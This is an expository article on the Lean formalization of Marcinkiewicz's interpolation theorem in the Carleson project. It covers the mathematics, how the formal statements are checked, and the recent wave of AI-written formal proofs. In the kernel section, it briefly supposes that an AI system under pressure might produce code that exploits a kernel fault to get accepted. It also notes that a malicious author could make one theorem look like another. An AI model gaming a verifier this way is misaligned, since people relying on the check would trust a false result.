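On 28 September 2026, Becker and colleagues reported that they had formalized the step from the interpolation theorem to convergence for L^p functions, but not the interpolation theorem itself. That theorem was still missing in late November 2026, when the Carleson project's *Formalization of a generalized Carleson's theorem* noted that the proof of carleson_hunt "still depends on sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

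For convergence alone, there is a way around the missing theorem. Let f be in L^p on an interval of length L, and choose q with 1 < q ≤ 2 and q < p < ∞. By Chebyshev's inequality, d_f(s) is at most (‖f‖_p/s)^p, and it is also at most L. Using the better bound at each height gives

‖f‖_(q,1) ≤ (pq/(p − q)) · L^(1/q−1/p) · ‖f‖_p.

Applying this to f − h shows that ‖f − h‖_(q,1) is small whenever ‖f − h‖_p is. The bound from ‖·‖_(q,1) to the weak L^q norm, which the project has already derived from restricted weak type, then controls the measure of the set where T(f − h) is large. The rest of the argument for continuous functions works as before. The case p = ∞ follows from any finite p. A strong L^p bound for the largest partial sum still requires interpolation.

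### Decreasing rearrangements

The decreasing rearrangement f* of a function f lists the values of |f| from largest to smallest. For t > 0,

f*(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 with d_f(s) ≤ t.

For example, let f be 2 on (0, 1), 5 on (1, 3), 0 on (3, 4), 3 on (4, 5), and 0 elsewhere. Then f* is 5 on (0, 2), 3 on (2, 3), 2 on (3, 4), and 0 afterwards, apart from the values at the jumps. Both functions have the same distribution function, and therefore the same Lorentz norms. In terms of f*, the Lorentz norm for finite r is

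‖f‖_(p,r) = ( ∫₀^∞ (t^(1/p) · f*(t))^r dt/t )^(1/r).

In the example, both formulas give ‖f‖_(2,1) = 8 + 2√3 + 4√2, or about 17.1. The L^2 norm is √63, about 7.9.

The general proof of Marcinkiewicz's theorem treats each point x separately, which works because ‖f‖_p^p is an integral over x. This does not work directly for a Lorentz norm with r ≠ p, because the contribution of the value at x depends on the measure of the set where |f| is larger, which the rearrangement of f records.

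The simplest case shows the advantage. Let T be an operator as in that case, with constants C₀ for L^1 and C₁ for L^∞. For a fixed t, cut f at the height f*(t). The truncation g is at most f*(t), so |Tg| ≤ C₁ · f*(t) almost everywhere. The complementary part b is non-zero on a set of measure at most t, so its L^1 norm is at most the integral of f* from 0 to t. By the weak bound, |Tb| exceeds (C₀/t) · ∫₀^t f*(v) dv on a set of measure at most t. Therefore

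(Tf)*(t) ≤ C₁ · f*(t) + (C₀/t) · ∫₀^t f*(v) dv ≤ (C₀ + C₁) · (1/t) ∫₀^t f*(v) dv.

The last expression is a constant times the running average of f*. So any norm that depends only on the rearrangement, and in which the running average is bounded, gives a bound for T. For the Lorentz norms, write

t^(1/p) · (1/t) ∫₀^t f*(v) dv = ∫₀¹ u^(−1/p) · (ut)^(1/p) · f*(ut) du.

Replacing t by ut does not change an integral with respect to dt/t. By Minkowski's integral inequality, for every r ≥ 1 and p > 1,

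‖Tf‖_(p,r) ≤ (C₀ + C₁) · (∫₀¹ u^(−1/p) du) · ‖f‖_(p,r) = (C₀ + C₁) · p/(p − 1) · ‖f‖_(p,r).

This proof still splits f at a height, but the height is determined by the measure of the set where |f| exceeds it. The norm is used only at the end, so the same argument works for every r. The argument also works for an endpoint of restricted weak type (p₀, p₀) if the average is replaced by t^(−1/p₀) ∫₀^t v^(1/p₀−1) · f*(v) dv.

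Portegies and Rothgang estimate that including Lorentz spaces from the start would have doubled or tripled the size of their project. Since the main Carleson formalization ended, contributors working on Hunt's extension have added about 5,000 lines, covering Lorentz spaces, their norms, and changes to a Mathlib definition. That is already as much as the original formalization of the interpolation theorem, and the version for Lorentz spaces is still unproved, so the estimate looks reasonable.

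Some of the new code already uses rearrangements. The Carleson project's *Carleson.ToMathlib.MeasureTheory.Function.LorentzSeminorm.TriangleInequality* proves the exact triangle inequality for ‖·‖_(p,r) when 1 ≤ r ≤ p. For other r ≥ 1, it proves the inequality with an extra factor of 2^(1/p). When p = 1 and r = ∞, this factor is 2, which the functions 1/x and 1/(1 − x) attain.

### Operators on several functions

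Another generalization concerns operators that take several functions at once. Van Doorn (2026), in *Towards formalizing variation estimates for commuting transformations*, a talk from May, describes an intended use in ergodic theory, which studies long-term averages in dynamical systems. Let U be a map from a space of total measure 1 to itself that preserves measure, such as a rotation of a circle. The ergodic average of f at x is the mean of f over the first k points x, Ux, U²x, and so on. For several such maps that commute with each other, one can average products instead:

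(1/k) Σ_(i=0)^(k−1) f₁(U₁^i x) ⋯ f_n(U_n^i x).

Hillel Furstenberg used averages of this kind in a 1977 proof of Szemerédi's theorem on arithmetic progressions. In 2007 Tao proved that these averages converge in norm for bounded functions. Van Doorn lists their convergence at almost every point as an open problem for two or more maps.

Variation estimates make norm convergence quantitative by bounding the total change in the averages along any increasing sequence of values of k. In 2023, Polona Durcik, Lenka Slavíková and Christoph Thiele proved such an estimate for three maps, with f₁ and f₂ in L^8 and f₃ in L^4. Interpolation replaces the exponents (8, 8, 4) with (6, 6, 6). This is plausible because relabelling the maps also gives the estimate for (8, 4, 8) and (4, 8, 8), and the mean of 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4 is 1/6.

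Van Doorn's slides state the multilinear theorem with only two endpoints. If an operator has weak bounds from L^p × ⋯ × L^p to L^p and from L^q × ⋯ × L^q to L^q, it should have a strong bound for every exponent between p and q. With two or more inputs, this is false without further assumptions. On (0, ∞), let I_a be the interval from 2^a to 2^(a+1), for every integer a, and let α_a and β_a be the averages of f and g over I_a. Define

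B(f, g) = Σ_(a+b=d) α_a · β_b on I_d.

For 1 ≤ p ≤ 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |B(f, g)(x)| ≤ (2/x)^(1/p) · ‖f‖_p · ‖g‖_p, so B satisfies the weak bound for all these p. Now let f equal 2^(−2a/3) · a^(−3/4) on I_a for a ≥ 1, and 0 elsewhere. The integral of f^(3/2) is the sum of a^(−9/8), which is finite. But on I_d, B(f, f) is at least 2^(−2d/3) · (d − 1) · (d/2)^(−3/2), so the integral of B(f, f)^(3/2) is at least a constant times the sum of d^(−3/4), which diverges. So the strong bound fails at p = 3/2, although the weak bounds hold at p = 1 and p = 2. Standard multilinear versions of the interpolation theorem assume bounds at more than two endpoints.

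## Who wrote the code, and what the computer check guarantees

The theorem had been in Lean for about two years by 7 October 2026, the date on Portegies and Rothgang's manuscript. Van Doorn began planning the Carleson project with the harmonic analysis group in Bonn in autumn 2023. The group had a 30-page proof of the metric space Carleson theorem, written for experts. Becker and colleagues recall that they tried very briefly to formalize it directly, then realized that they needed a blueprint. The project opened to contributors in June 2024.

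By September 2024, the project's documentation described a complete proof of the interpolation theorem, in a single file with fourteen sections. That version covered only functions with values in normed spaces. In it, t was an ordinary real number, so each formula for an interpolated exponent contained two conversions. The generalization to functions that can take infinite values was still on the task list in January 2025, and the main formalization was complete that July. The proof now fills several files, and t has the same type as the exponents. The code excerpts in both papers come from a frozen version of August 2026.

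The theorem takes about 5,000 lines of new Lean code, and the accompanying changes to Mathlib take about 2,500 more. The whole Carleson project had 35,600 lines when it was finished, not counting blank lines and comments, and 9,600 of these are meant for Mathlib. If Portegies and Rothgang also left out blank lines and comments, their code for the theorem makes up about a seventh of the project and half of the part meant for Mathlib.

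Many of these lines record steps that a paper would skip. One lemma in the Carleson project's file only reorders six factors, from a·b·c·d·e·f to a·c·e·(b·d·f). The 2024 version has eight lemmas with formulas for the exponent σ, two of them for infinite endpoint exponents.

Fourteen people wrote most of the Carleson code, and fourteen others made smaller contributions. At least one other contributor had to approve each change. For most lemmas, van Doorn had already written the Lean statement and the blueprint supplied the proof, so people could work on a lemma without knowing how it fitted into the whole. But the blueprint covered only the simplest case of the interpolation theorem, so Portegies and Rothgang had to choose both the statement and the proof of the general theorem.

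### The claim to be first

Portegies and Rothgang write that theirs is, "to our knowledge", the first formalization of the theorem in any prover. They looked at the main libraries with related material. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light have the basics of Fourier series but, according to Becker and colleagues, no more advanced tools such as real interpolation. Mizar has only discrete Fourier transforms, and Rocq has the maximal function on the line. Mathlib has Fourier series and some further Fourier analysis from Moritz Doll's work on tempered distributions.

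The most closely related work, *Blueprint for the collaborative Formalization Seminar*, also comes from Bonn and contains a detailed proof of the Riesz–Thorin theorem in ordinary language. It starts from the maximum modulus principle, which Mathlib already has, and goes on to bounds for Fourier coefficients. Riesz–Thorin is a different theorem from Marcinkiewicz's and does not cover the maximal function.

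Searches for the theorem by name on the web, in preprints and in news reports find no earlier formalization. These searches are less reliable for AI-written libraries, where the theorem could be an unannounced lemma in a larger proof. *Lean Pool* (2026), for example, describes an AI-maintained archive and lists nearly two hundred projects, mostly by their main results. Some are in analysis, such as the Rellich–Kondrachov embedding theorem and the pointwise ergodic theorem. *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* (2026) describes another AI-assisted project in hard analysis. Its main results concern solutions of elliptic equations, and none is an interpolation theorem.

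The dates are better evidence, and they make an earlier AI-written proof unlikely. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, Taylor (2026) recalls a message from February 2026 suggesting that language models should now be able to formalize research papers. The first version of the interpolation theorem was already seventeen months old by then. An AI-written library may well contain a second proof by now. An older, unpublished proof by a person remains possible, which is presumably why Portegies and Rothgang hedge.

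### What the kernel certifies

For the interpolation theorem, the kernel has checked every step, from Minkowski's inequality to the reordering of six factors.

The Bonn proof of Riesz–Thorin has a small gap that a reader could easily miss, but the kernel would not accept the step as written. To pass from simple functions to a general f in L^p, the proof takes simple functions f_n that converge to f and cuts all of them at height 1. This step requires the parts where |f_n| ≥ 1 to converge to the part where |f| ≥ 1, which can fail. For example, let f equal 1 on (0, 1) and 0 elsewhere, and let f_n = (1 − 1/n) · f. Then f_n converges to f, but |f_n| is always below 1, so the upper part of f_n is 0 while the upper part of f is all of f. Cutting at a height that |f| takes only on a set of measure zero easily repairs the proof.

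The kernel can have faults. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem of one in August 2026. Such a fault could in principle let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. The risk seems small for a theorem that has been in textbooks for decades, when people wrote the formal proof and broadly followed one of those textbooks. It is a greater concern for code from an AI system under pressure to produce something the kernel accepts.

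Even if Lean's kernel is correct, a formal statement may not mean what its readers think. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n". Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved.

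A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice, because the statement can still be proved. In the interpolation theorem, the hypothesis t ∈ Ioo 0 1 puts t strictly between 0 and 1. If someone had typed Ioo 1 0 instead, t would have to be both above 1 and below 0, which is impossible, so the theorem would hold trivially. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and the name and most of the statement would look right.

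### Checking the statements

Becker and colleagues collected the statements of the Carleson project's main theorems, along with all the definitions they need beyond Mathlib, in a single file of 170 lines. Anyone who trusts Mathlib can find out what the theorems say by reading this file, which is about 0.5% of the project. About a quarter of the file consists of basic definitions that will soon move to Mathlib, where reviewers will check them carefully.

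A tool called comparator then verifies that the project proves the theorem stated in that file. Lean lets its users extend the language, and a malicious author could use this to make one theorem look like another. Becker and colleagues describe the check as robust even against such code.

They also use the classical Carleson theorem as a test. Its statement is easy to read because it needs only one definition from outside Mathlib, the partial Fourier sum. The project derived it from the more complicated metric space theorem, which would hardly have been possible if that theorem's statement had contained a serious mistake.

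A complete check of Carleson's theorem also covers the proof of the interpolation theorem, which the code uses to bound the maximal function. It gives much less assurance about the interpolation theorem's statement, because the Carleson theorems can be stated without the weak norm, weak type or subadditivity almost everywhere. Reading the 170 lines therefore doesn't settle whether those definitions are right, but they are short, and a reader can go through them in the project's documentation. Someone could also write a similar file for the interpolation theorem and run comparator on it.

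The maximal function serves as a test of the interpolation theorem, much as the classical theorem does for the metric space theorem. To apply the interpolation theorem to it, the project had to supply an actual t and prove every hypothesis, which would have been impossible if t had to lie in Ioo 1 0. But this application has endpoints (1, 1) and (∞, ∞) and A = 1, so a version that required equal input and output exponents would have passed the same test. To check the statement for unequal exponents, one has to read it or prove another test case, such as the bound for the operator S that averages f over the interval from x to x + r.

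Statements in other projects can take far more reading to understand. Buzzard mentions the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The proof is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and its statement depends on definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof, takes even more reading.

| Statement | Lines to read beyond Mathlib |
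|---|---|
| Main theorems of the Carleson project | 170 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 |

Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition of one group would probably make the list of groups wrong, and the theorem false. The same reasoning gives some evidence that the interpolation theorem is stated correctly. Its hypotheses are sharp in several places, so many mistakes, such as leaving out q₀ ≠ q₁, would have made it false and impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't rule out mistakes that weaken the theorem.

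### AI in the Carleson project and since

Becker and colleagues declare that they used generative AI only in minor ways, mostly to find results already in Lean and to search the literature. People wrote the vast majority of the code. The one exception they name is a contribution made after the project was finished, which includes some code that the AI agent Aristotle generated and the contributor then edited. Becker and colleagues wrote the paper themselves, using AI tools to check for typos and suggest minor fixes.

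By autumn 2026, people were producing many formalizations in a very different way. Within a month of that message in February, Taylor and a collaborator had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean. The code was very poor at first but has improved greatly since. More than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have now verified papers this way. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough to learn how to check that the statements were right.

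*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives basic prompts meant for papers of under 150 pages that are self-contained apart from what Mathlib provides. Since the model writes the proofs, the mathematician mainly needs to learn to read Lean. The three practised this by having a model translate a theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and tried to tell which was which.

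Large companies formalize mathematics on a larger scale. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a growing collection of AI-formalized papers. All of its proofs pass the kernel without "sorry", but Google DeepMind warns on the site that people still need to check whether the Lean statements match those in the papers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code, in the same week that Portegies and Rothgang dated their manuscript. Buzzard counts 290 results with such code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

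Some projects combine the two ways of working. Joris Roos, who co-wrote the Carleson formalization, has since formalized an estimate for the trilinear Hilbert transform, an operator that maps three functions in L^3 to one in L^1. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) notes that Roos worked from a blueprint based on OpenAI's argument.

### Verifying one paper or building a library

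Liehr and colleagues distinguish "one-off" verification from building a reusable library. One-off code only has to compile and prove the intended statement, so its quality hardly matters. Quality is essential in a library because other people have to be able to find, understand and apply the results.

One-off verification is most useful when a result is new or its proof is hard to read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but its Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct. Three papers from OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error. Taylor also uses verification during research. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts,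 and a mistake in one can spoil the whole paper. Verifying each part before moving on lets researchers take more risks with the next.

A one-off formal proof adds little when nobody doubts the theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last open entry on a twenty-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. The proof has 13 million lines, about 365 times as many as the Carleson project, and Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. Avigad and colleagues call it impressive but expect it to have little ongoing value. They had a similar experience with AI-generated code for the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. The team that had been formalizing the result found it easier to start again than to clean up this code, though they still used a lot of AI help for the new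 version.

Nobody doubts Marcinkiewicz's theorem, so the case for formalizing it rests almost entirely on reuse. The extra work by Portegies and Rothgang matters for this reason. The simplest case would have been enough for Carleson's theorem, but someone studying the Fourier transform or the operator S would have had to start again. Their work also changed Mathlib, where the extended norms now help with other functions that take infinite values. A model asked only to verify the theorem would not have needed to redesign Mathlib's definitions.

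However, the argument for human-led work is weaker than it was in 2024. Taylor still thinks that formalizing a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because one has to find the best statement and the most efficient proof. But AI can also help build libraries. David Muñoz-Lahoz started one for Banach lattices, a part of functional analysis, with AI writing code, and within two months it contained the core theory. If someone began formalizing the interpolation theorem today, it would probably make sense for people to settle the definitions and the statement and for a model to write most of the 5,000 lines.

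### The move into Mathlib

By 28 September 2026, Mathlib had accepted 111 sets of changes from the Carleson project, and five more were under review. These include much of the work on extended norms. The interpolation theorem is still in the project's folder for results intended for Mathlib.

Code outside Mathlib needs regular upkeep because changes to Mathlib and Lean break old proofs. In *Floris van Doorn* (Degenne, 2026), an online discussion of van Doorn's January talk, Buzzard worried that someone might one day need Carleson's theorem when its proof runs only on a version of Lean that is years out of date. Rothgang was less concerned, expecting volunteers to keep the code running. AI could also regenerate broken proofs.

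Rothgang explained in the same discussion why the project does not plan to move everything to Mathlib. The interpolation theorem and the maximal function clearly belong there because people will reuse them. The case for including Carleson's theorem is weaker, and much of the code specific to it is so far from Mathlib's standard that improving it would take a very large effort.

A note in the Carleson project's documentation calls the interpolation theorem "highly desirable" for Mathlib but adds that the ideal proof strategy is not yet clear. It suggests that generalizing the theorem to Lorentz spaces first might be better. The L^p theorem would then follow as a special case, and Mathlib would not have to maintain two long proofs of overlapping results.

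That would favour decreasing rearrangements over the present proof. But a Lorentz version would replace the Lean theorem only if it were as general in other respects. The version in UCLA's notes is not, because it requires sublinear operators and exponents of at least 1.

The note recommends moving other files first, such as those on weak type and the prerequisites of the proof. That makes sense under either plan, because the rearrangement proof also needs the weak norm and Minkowski's integral inequality. The inequality may first need a more general form.
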